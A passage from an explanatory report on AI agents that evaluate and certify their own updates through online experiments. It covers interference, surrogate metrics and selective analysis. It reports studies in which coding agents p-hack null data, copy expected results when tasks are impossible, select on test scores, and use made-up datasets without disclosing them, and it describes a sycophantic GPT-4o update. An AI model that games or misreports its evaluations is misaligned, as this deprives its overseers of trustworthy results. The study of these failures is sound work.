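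An agent that trusts its p-values could be badly misled. When Si compared two identical versions on separate data, 60 to 94% of the tests were significant, depending on the metric, instead of 5%. The formula counts each user as an observation, but in any test of a training procedure, each trained model is only one observation. A valid test would need several separately trained models for each version, each with even less data.

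Si proposes a compromise in which each model trains on all the data but gives more weight to examples that its own version was likely to produce. This reduced the average error to 0.005 and the standard deviation to 0.012, but the false positive rates were still 9%, 11% and 45% on the three metrics. Freezing both models during the test kept the false positive rate near 5%. However, the average error was 0.047, almost as large as with pooled data, because a frozen candidate never learns from the behaviour it causes.

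There is little live evidence on separated data. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on one advertiser's traffic. A reference model that learned while serving all of that traffic had a cost per click of 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a model trained on shared data and 10.74 for one trained on separate data. A model trained with a filter that dropped the other version's examples wherever that version had bid more for the advertising space came much closer to the reference, at 20.02. However, the comparison lasted three days, and the 95% intervals for the reference model (13 to 32) and the separate-data model (7 to 17) overlap.

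### What a dashboard can show

An agent that sees only the averages of its two groups cannot tell interference from improvement. In the ride example, it sees 55 and 45 whether the control half would otherwise have taken 45 rides or 50.

Experimenters can learn more from records of individual users. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for a single experiment. The experimenter guesses how interference might travel, for example through friends, and checks whether people with more treated friends have different outcomes. The experimenter then redraws the friends' assignments at random many times and checks whether the real assignments predict outcomes better than the redrawn ones. A wrong guess does not cause false alarms, but it makes the method likely to miss real interference. The method also needs some users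 to be more exposed than others, and exposure barely differs between users when one model trains on everybody's data.

Running the test at several traffic shares requires no such guess. Without interference, the measured effect should stay about the same as more users get the candidate. In one LinkedIn marketplace test it fell, as expected when more competitors have the same advantage. On social networks it more often rises, because people comment more when their friends do. LinkedIn now uses these methods to screen all its marketplace experiments for interference.

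A steady effect is not proof that interference is absent. In the earlier example with pooled data, the clicks per 1,000 recommendations at three shares would be:

| Users on the candidate | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.6 | 61.6 | +2 | 59.8 |
| 50% | 58.0 | 60.0 | +2 | 59.0 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 58.4 | +2 | 58.2 |

The candidate leads by two clicks at every traffic share, so an agent that tracked only the difference would miss the problem. But the average over all users falls as the candidate gets more traffic, and Li and colleagues propose this fall as the warning sign. The ride-hailing firm would likewise measure a 22% gain at every share while its total stayed at 100 rides.

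Companies often raise the share in stages anyway, so this check can require little extra work. But the overall average also changes with the season, the news and other launches, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a gain as small as the 0.07% that AgentX's main-feed launches averaged. Running different shares at the same time in randomly chosen markets would solve this, provided that each market has its own model, but the precision would then depend on the number of markets. An agent could analyse such an experiment, but to run one it would need permission to set the share for whole markets and access to results for users outside its own test.

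## Does the metric stand for the goal?

A test can be free of interference, run for its planned length on new users, and still certify a harmful update because it measured the wrong thing. This happened at Bing when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked useful compared with the search results.

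Both increases were real effects of the bug. At the time, Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and many projects had incentives to raise these two figures. A greedy gate that used queries or revenue per user would have accepted the bug.

Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, objected to using either metric alone. They split the number of queries into three factors:

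queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user makes 20 queries a month, in ten sessions of two queries each. If bad results raise queries per session to 2.4 but reduce sessions to 9.5 a month, total queries still rise to 22.8. The drop in sessions per user is the warning sign. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of how it judges experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. Sigerson and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports this choice. Bing deliberately made its results worse, and users put more effort into refining their queries but gradually returned less often.

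### When a surrogate misleads

A surrogate metric is a quantity that an experimenter measures because the real goal is too slow, rare or costly to measure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good one. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should tell you nothing more about their outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the real outcome, the condition is

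T ⊥ Y | S,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given". Any effect of the treatment on the outcome must then show up in the surrogate.

A correlation between the surrogate and the goal is much weaker than this. Suppose the company in the customer-support example wants customers to stay another year and uses "request resolved" as a surrogate. The candidate's brusque replies make more customers give up, and the system marks their requests as resolved.

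| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests marked resolved | 600 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Customers who stay, if resolved | 540 of 600 (90%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Customers who stay, if unresolved | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| All customers who stay | 780 (78%) | 740 (74%) |

Under both versions, customers with resolved requests are more likely to stay. The candidate raises the share of resolved requests by ten percentage points, which is highly significant with 1,000 customers per version, but it also loses four more customers in every hundred. Prentice's condition fails because customers with resolved requests have a 90% chance of staying under the incumbent and only an 80% chance under the candidate.

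Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a medical example. A drug reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, and regulators approved it. Later trials found it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

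*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a perfect correlation between metric and goal does not ensure that a change that raises the metric also advances the goal. For example, a satisfaction score might equal minutes watched under the incumbent, and minutes watched minus ten under the candidate. The correlation is perfect within each group, but a candidate that adds five minutes of watching lowers the satisfaction score by five.

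*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for spotting the danger. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the brusque replies do. The second is whether the surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because they share a cause. For example, people with more free time may watch more videos and keep their subscriptions, so getting them to watch more may not keep them subscribed. The third is whether the treatment might move the surrogate for people whose outcome does not depend on it, such as heavy viewers who would have stayed anyway.

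### Predicting the long run from the short run

One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses an experiment, which records who got the treatment and their short-term outcomes, and a historical dataset, which records both short-term and long-term outcomes. They use the historical data to predict a person's long-term outcome from their short-term outcomes and background. This prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's treatment and control groups.

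In the simplest case, this means multiplying each short-term effect by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a smaller class raises maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. If the historical data links each maths point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate and each reading point to 0.25, the predicted rise in the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points.

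The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. Treatment must be as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. Prentice's condition must hold for the short-term outcomes taken together. And the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in both datasets. The support example breaks the second assumption. In the incumbent's records, 90% of customers with resolved requests stay, and 60% of the others do. A company using these rates would predict 81% retention for the candidate, whose actual retention is 74%. The two datasets would not reveal the error. Athey and colleagues show that Prentice's condition cannot be tested until someone observes the long-term outcome in the experiment itself.

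Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job-training programme with nine years of data from four places. They held back the long-term results for Riverside and used the other three places to learn the relation between early and long-term results. With employment data from the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the programme's true nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's.

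The largest check on online experiments is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 1,098 changed versions of Netflix's recommendation algorithms with their controls. It predicted each version's 63-day result from its first 14 days, and the statistical conclusions from the predicted and actual results agreed about 95% of the time. This agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched 79% of the results.

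The launch figures are more informative. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% had a significant gain at 63 days and none was significantly harmful. Those launches included 65% of all the versions with a significant gain. This is good evidence that two weeks of a metric can predict two months of the same metric. But the study used early values of a metric to predict that metric's 63-day average, which includes the first 14 days, so it is not evidence that the metric stands for what Netflix ultimately wants.

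Elsewhere the index is less accurate, and the direction of its error varies. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared it with the actual results of nine long-run trials in development economics and found that it tended to be too low. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) argues that it tends to be too high on digital platforms, because factors that affect both early engagement and staying, such as a person's general interest in the service, inflate the link between the two. An agent therefore can't correct the index with a standard adjustment.

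### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. The company ran the model on sets of test questions, had expert testers talk to it, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

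Some expert testers objected that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process measured it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

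OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone made the model sycophantic when combined. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then counted ratings of the same kind. It was a weak check on this change, because a model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are better. The ratings accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but a user who is encouraged to make a rash decision may rate the answer highly and regret the decision a month later.

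OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began a full rollback on the Monday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B test looks good. This is the company's own account, and it gives no effect sizes, so outsiders can't judge how favourable the test was.

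The case is a problem for self-certification because the useful warning came from testers and never appeared in a metric. People at OpenAI could argue about whether to trust the testers, but an acceptance gate that takes only scores as input would have approved the update.

### What the agents measure

YouTube's system uses surrogate measures at three levels. The offline agent's scores stand in for live results, the training reward stands in for the live business metrics, and those metrics stand in for long-term satisfaction. Wang and colleagues don't name the live metrics, but they describe the rewards as targeting long-term engagement.

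The system can check its offline scores. Both agents see the live results in the journal, and the offline agent's instructions tell it to favour directions that have done well live. This helps it avoid changes that lower the loss but have failed with real viewers. The link between the live metrics and satisfaction is much harder to check. About 100 possible signals bear on satisfaction, including survey answers, watch time and whether people return, and no experiment observes satisfaction itself. (An agent that rewrites the reward also changes the yardstick, which is a separate problem.)

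One of the launched changes raised one live metric without a detectable gain in another. After adding a new gate to the ranking network, the agents refined the gate with a different mathematical function. The refinement raised the watch page's own metric by 0.12% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.19%), but the estimated change for YouTube as a whole was −0.02% (−0.05% to 0.01%).

The site-wide figure is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the change harmed YouTube, but it doesn't support the claim that the change improved YouTube either. A viewer who watches one more video from the watch page and one fewer from the home page raises the watch-page metric and leaves the site-wide metric unchanged. The change therefore passes if the certificate is for the watch page, but the result is inconclusive if the certificate is for YouTube as a whole.

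To handle conflicting metrics, *AgentX*'s evaluation agent calculates a "lifetime-value exchange score", a weighted sum of several business objectives. A slight fall in one metric does not block a change. The argument for this is that metrics are noisy. With ten independent guardrail metrics, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change would trigger at least one alarm 22% of the time.

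The drawback is that the decision now depends on the weights. Suppose a change raises watch time by 0.10% and lowers retention, the share of users who keep coming back, by 0.01%. If the score weights retention five times as heavily as watch time, the change scores 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05 and passes. If retention is really worth 15 times as much as watch time, the true value is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. Adding users to the test would make both measurements more precise but would not correct the weight.

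Kuaishou's study of new model designs shows that designs that do well offline can fail to improve live results. Of the 104 designs that beat the simplified baseline offline, 22 were tested live, five had positive results and two were fit to launch. *AgentX* treats beating that baseline as necessary but not sufficient for real value.

Only five of the 22 offline winners tested live (23%) had a positive live result, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 45%. This drop is better evidence about the offline score than the drop from 104 to 22, most of which came from the company's choice of which designs to test live. But it still doesn't show whether the offline score predicts live results, because *AgentX* reports no live tests of designs that lost offline. If the company had also tested a few of those live, it could compare the two success rates.

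AgentX's instruction loop uses an even weaker surrogate, a language model's rating of the agents' written output. Over five rounds of edits to the brainstorm agent's instructions, the average rating rose from 75% to 98% of the maximum. The accepted edits required each idea to cite its evidence, explain how it would help the business and specify where to implement it. These requirements are sensible and probably make ideas easier to code, but the replay doesn't test whether viewers respond better to the resulting changes. The loop also draws new tasks and rating criteria each round, so part of the rise could come from easier tasks.

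Searching for high scores makes every surrogate less reliable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a team that finds that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement. If the team then sends users a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement rises without any change in the causes that linked it to day-60 engagement.

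The effect resembles the winner's curse. Suppose each candidate's true effect on the surrogate is the sum of its effect on the goal and an unrelated effect on the surrogate alone, and that both vary equally between candidates. Then, on average, only half of a winner's gain on the surrogate is a gain on the goal. Larger tests remove the ordinary winner's curse but not this effect, because the winner really did improve the surrogate. The effect requires only many candidates and a rule that keeps the best, so it can occur without any tampering with the score.

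### Late harms and rare harms

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often a short-term gain turns into a long-term loss, and the experts largely agreed that this is rare. Microsoft once looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and couldn't find one. The experts also thought that the published literature overstates the problem, since reversals make interesting papers. But companies run few long experiments, so nobody has a systematic count.

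The known exceptions are often changes to how a platform judges the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, removing some that counted against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month this group saw about 0.4% more posts and was more active on most measures, but after two years it was less active. YouTube made the opposite change, ranking "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. An agent that judged both changes by watch time or activity in the first few weeks would have made the wrong decision each time. Agents that edit ranking formulas and rewards make this kind of change, so the low overall rate of reversals is less reassuring in their case.

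More often, the long-term effect has the same direction as the short-term effect but a different size. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its final effect on how many people visit each day. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test measures only about 28% of it. Short tests also overrepresent heavy users, because people who rarely visit may not appear during the test.

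Some harms are so rare that a test may not contain one. Suppose a harm occurs independently with probability p on each task, and n tasks pass without it. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit, and since −ln 0.05 is about 3, it is roughly

p ≈ 3 / n.

In the support example, the candidate handled 2,000 requests. If none of them led to a serious error, such as deleting a customer's account, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, on the rate of such errors. The system handles 4,000 requests a week after full adoption, so this test result is compatible with up to six serious errors a week. A coding agent that completes 200 benchmark tasks without a destructive action could still take such an action in up to one in 67 tasks.

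Comparing two versions takes far more data. If the incumbent causes a harm once in 10,000 tasks and the candidate doubles the rate, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 235,000 tasks per version. At ChatGPT's scale, a harm that affects one in 100,000 users each week would reach 5,000 people. Ruling out a rate that high at 95% confidence would take a test of 300,000 users with no cases.

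The rule also holds only if someone would have noticed the harm. OpenAI's evaluations showed no excess sycophancy because none of them measured it. A harm that takes six months to appear will not show up in a two-week test, however many users take part. For both kinds of harm, an upper limit of 3/n is far too low. Deliberately searching for failures, as the expert testers did informally, can find problems that random sampling would probably miss.

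### Why not wait for the real outcome?

Waiting is often impractical even when the real outcome is visible. Chou (2026) explains in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that Netflix can see whether members stay at the end of an experiment, but most changes affect retention too little for ordinary tests to detect. Suppose 95% of subscribers renew each month and a good change raises this to 95.1%. Detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 740,000 subscribers per version. A platform that insisted on samples this large could run very few tests and would miss most of its good ideas.

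Shorter tests also let a company run more of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the gains that the index misses, while switching from two-month to two-week tests could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%. So the faster, less reliable method probably finds more improvements in total. The calculation assumes that extra tests require few resources and that the supply of good ideas doesn't run out. The second assumption may hold for agents, which can produce ideas far faster than live traffic can test them.

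Chou's own proposal is to use both metrics and let their weights depend on the size of the test:

blended effect = a × effect on the surrogate + (1 − a) × effect on the goal.

The weight a is chosen to maximise the total gain on the goal across many experiments. In a small test, the goal's measured effect is mostly noise, so the surrogate gets most of the weight. The goal's share grows with the size of the test and would reach 100% in an infinitely large one. With the settings of Chou's simulations, the formula gives the goal 7% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 89% with 20,000. The surrogate still gets some weight at 20,000 because its true effects in this example are typically ten times as large as the goal's.

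The formula also implies that a stricter significance threshold shifts weight back towards the surrogate, since only a precise metric can pass it. An agent that runs many tests and tightens its threshold to avoid accepting changes that won by chance may therefore rely more on a metric that doesn't quite measure the goal.

Whatever the weights, someone has to check the surrogate against the real outcome. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought even a few long experiments were very valuable for this. Netflix, which has more experiments to draw on, used 123 past tests to compare a new surrogate with the old one before applying the new one to 257 others, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*.

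An agent could use a journal of past experiments to look for a surrogate, such as clicks, that predicts retention. Correlating the measured effects on clicks and retention across experiments can mislead it, because a group that happens to contain keener users will have both more clicks and higher retention. The two effects will then be correlated even if no change ever did anything. The agent can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and measuring the effect on clicks in one half and the effect on retention in the other, since chance differences between the groups are independent across the halves.

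A surrogate that passes such a check is trustworthy only for changes like those in the past experiments. For example, a surrogate learned from tests of notifications can be badly wrong about changes to ranking. The past experiments are also a biased sample, because companies tend to stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves little evidence about how the surrogate behaves when a change does harm. An agent that keeps proposing new kinds of change would need new long experiments to check that its metric still works for them.

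## Does the agent analyse and report its tests faithfully?

A good metric still leaves many ways to calculate a result. The agent in the customer-support example must decide which days to count, which customers to include, how to treat extreme cases and which statistical method to use. Each decision may have several reasonable options, and each option gives a slightly different p-value. An agent that tries several analyses and reports only the one that comes out significant is p-hacking.

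Suppose the new prompt makes no difference and half the customers are new. If the agent tests all customers together, then new and returning customers separately, the chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% to about 11%. With three time windows, these three groups, two rules for outliers and two statistical methods, one experiment has 36 possible analyses. If they were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 84%. They share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. The agent's journal may show only one entry for this whole search, whereas it would show 36 if the agent had tested 36 candidates.

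Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, state the problem precisely. Let q be one possible analysis, p_q its p-value, and Q the analysis that the agent ends up reporting. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid test guarantees that

P(p_q ≤ α) ≤ α

for an analysis chosen before anyone sees the data. A reader of the agent's report needs the same limit among the cases in which the agent picks q:

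P(p_q ≤ α | Q = q) ≤ α.

The second guarantee can fail if the agent looks at the results before choosing an analysis, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The two guarantees are the same if the choice of analysis is independent of the p-value.

### When changing the analysis is harmless

According to *AgentX*, the evaluation agent adapts its statistical method to the data. If it has records of users from before the test, it uses a method such as CUPED, which subtracts the part of each user's result that their earlier behaviour predicts. CUPED multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between users' behaviour before and during the test. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of users would. If the data does not meet the method's assumptions, the agent compares how much each group changed since before the test (difference-in-differences)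 or compares the two groups directly.

Whether this fallback does harm depends on what triggers it. A rule such as "use CUPED if 90% of users have two weeks of history" is harmless, because the history predates the test and the candidate cannot have changed it. But if the agent calculates both the CUPED result and the direct comparison, then finds a reason to prefer whichever is significant, its false positive rate is about 8% at a correlation of 0.7. The final report could look the same in both cases.

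An agent can also safely make some choices after the data arrives if it cannot see which group is which. For example, it might set an outlier limit from the pooled data, without knowing whether a higher or lower limit would favour the candidate.

Even a rule written in advance can mislead if the candidate affects which data the rule removes. Suppose the incumbent takes ten minutes on every request. The candidate takes nine minutes on 99% of requests but gets stuck for five hours on the rest, so its average is 11.9 minutes. A rule that drops every request over an hour removes only the ones where the candidate got stuck, so the candidate appears a minute faster.

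AgentX shortens or moves the observation window when data is missing, which carries the same risk. This is sensible if a logging fault affected both groups equally, but if the candidate crashed and produced no logs, moving the window would remove its worst days from the test. The agent's verdict records the statistical method, the window and any caveats, so a reviewer can see which analysis it used. To judge whether the agent chose that analysis because of its result, the reviewer would also need a list of the analyses it tried and dropped.

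### What agents find in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues gave coding agents data from a simulated trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, six and 12 months after the programme, and the programme had no effect on any of them. In the prompt, the researchers asked each agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and encouraged it to explore the data.

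Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and its GPT-6-Luna did so in 97 of 99 datasets. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, an agent that tested each one once would find at least one significant result 60% of the time. Opus's rate is about what testing every outcome and reporting the best would produce. Luna's rate is too high for that, so it must usually have searched further, for example by trying subgroups or different control variables.

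The prompt asked for a finding, so these rates don't show how often the agents would p-hack if asked a neutral question. But a developer who tells an agent to find an improvement worth launching is making much the same request. Some agents tried to correct their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which analyses to count after seeing the data.

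The agents' analyses were mostly sound. When the team ran the finished programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. So an agent may explore one dataset freely, provided it then runs its chosen analysis unchanged, and only once, on new users.

If new data is unavailable, Gunsilius and colleagues propose replaying the agent. They draw many smaller samples from the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They call a sample favourable if the p-value is at least as low as the original one. Fresh copies of the agent then analyse samples of both kinds without knowing what the first copy chose. If u is the original p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of favourable and other samples on which the agent picks the same analysis again, the corrected p-value is

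u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀).

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in favourable samples and in the others, the p-value needs no correction. In one test, Luna analysed survey data on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.012. In the replays, it made the same choice in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The corrected p-value is about 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still significant.

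On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of significant results from 98% to 5.1%. It took 640 replays per analysis and also made real effects harder to detect. When a programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the agents' own programs on new data. To use the correction on a self-improving agent, its operator would also have to restore the exact version of the agent and its journal from before the analysis.

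Agents differed in whether the result influenced their choice of analysis. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis whatever the result.

### Estimates and verdicts

An agent can also calculate its estimates fairly and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already tested on the same data. Each agent did the whole study, from the research plan to the written conclusion, 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the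 results that best matched the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, asked to confirm | Codex, neutral | Codex, asked to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly supporting the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

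The changes in the estimates were small enough to be due to chance, but Claude Code's verdicts almost completely reversed. Under the neutral prompt, its plans often set a demanding criterion for the verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When it was asked to confirm the hypothesis, 12 of its 20 plans had no criterion, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared support. Only three runs loosened a standard, one of them by accepting a p-value of 0.10.

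Codex mostly did not comply with the request. None of its runs relaxed the significance threshold, and the share of its estimates that were significant in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. However, it more often accepted a hypothesis if either of two immigration measures supported it, which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass.

This suggests that an acceptance gate should use a fixed program to turn the estimates into a decision, following a rule written before the test. That would have prevented most of Claude Code's reversals, but it would not stop an agent from searching for a favourable estimate, as Luna did. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran 53 analyses per study on average, although its plans called for about 20, so it had many estimates to choose from.

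### Beliefs, requests and refusals

Telling an agent what to believe has had different effects in different AI models. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposing views on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which result to report. The difference appeared even when the team scrambled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

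The agents' notes show how this happened. An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got similar negative estimates. The first treated them as evidence, while the second suspected that differences between countries explained the result and added more controls. Both reactions are defensible. An agent that believes in its own candidate could likewise accept good results at once and keep looking for faults in bad ones.

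Newer models may no longer slant their results toward an assigned view. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got a similar result with Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. But Luna is the model that found significant results in almost every dataset with no effects, so a model can resist a stated opinion and still produce a false finding when asked for a finding.

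Miao and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies of whether agents p-hack, one by Asher and colleagues. Standard prompts and prompts that hinted at a preferred direction shifted the agents' estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them.

Some models refuse plainly improper requests. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか* (roughly, "How far does generative AI refuse research misconduct?"), asked chatbots to remove outliers after a non-significant result. Claude consistently refused, while ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80% of the time. All three complied with at least 75% of requests involving arbitrary stopping, which the study treats as a grey area. Their compliance on stopping is more worrying for self-certification, because many agents' test procedures build in optional stopping. Occasional refusals are also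 weak protection in an automated loop. If a model complies with 30% of improper requests and each response is independent, it has an 83% chance of complying at least once in five requests.

Knowing the expected answer can affect an agent's report even when nobody asks for a particular result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code from 54 published papers. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of the requested results and Codex 62.1%. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents identified all ten in every run.

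The team then added the original papers, which contained the published results. Claude Code identified the impossible tasks only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%. In the other cases, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the change is large for Claude Code. A self-improving agent is in a similar position if its instructions include the gain it predicted for its own candidate, because that gain is the most convenient number to report if the live test fails to produce usable data.

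### Selection after seeing the test results

AI scientist systems automate a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task of classifying strings of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems could not have memorised its answers.

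The team tested how the systems chose which experiments to report, using five completed projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores so that the best project on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that selects properly would still choose the same project, because test data is meant only for a final check. Both systems instead tended to favour projects with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. A test score used to select the winner is no longer an independent check on it and tends to overstate its performance, an effect known as the winner's curse.

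The systems did better on other checks. To detect whether they trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues gave some of that data wrong labels, so that a system that had not trained on it could not be expected to score above a known ceiling. Neither system trained on the test data. The researchers also found no signs that the systems deliberately reported only the more flattering of two metrics, although the systems sometimes replaced the requested metric or chose one based on the order in which the metrics were listed.

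One run of Agent Laboratory scored 71% when the ceiling was 70%. Its code had evaluated only part of the test set. Another run made up its own dataset and recorded in its log that this was for faster prototyping. Neither finished paper mentioned the change. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or made-up datasets in several runs and sometimes left this out of the paper.

The agents also chose benchmarks unreliably. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47.1% of its benchmarks from the easiest of five groups when the task description included the best previous scores, and 18.0% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks, but in 82.4% of its selections it took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered.

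Such problems are hard to see in a finished report. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. In the study by Miao and colleagues, another AI system's review passed 137 of the 160 reports written by agents with opposing beliefs. A majority of human reviewers also approved 31 of the 40 they read. Even careful reviewers could have missed the fault, because each analysis was reasonable by itself and the problem was how the agent had selected it.

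### When a model grades its own system

In AgentX's instruction loop, a language model scores the output of the old and new instructions. Over five rounds, the loop raised the brainstorm agent's average score from 3.76 to 4.90 out of 5. The comparison within each round is reasonably fair because both versions get the same tasks and rating criteria, but the rise across the five rounds is much weaker evidence.

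The main reason is that each round uses new tasks and criteria. *AgentX* says that scores can rise, fall or level off partly because of this. Running the original and final instructions on one new set of tasks would separate the effect of better instructions from that of easier tasks.

The edits and the scoring criteria also come from the same pool of past sessions, so an agent can score well by filling in every field the judge checks, even if its ideas are no better.

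Small samples add noise to the comparison between versions. In the runs for which *AgentX* gives settings, each round used ten tasks. If the difference between the old and new versions varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.16. The average score rose by only 0.03 points between the fourth and fifth rounds. One description of the loop requires a gain above a set threshold, while another accepts any positive difference. The second rule is a greedy gate, so an edit could be accepted by luck alone.

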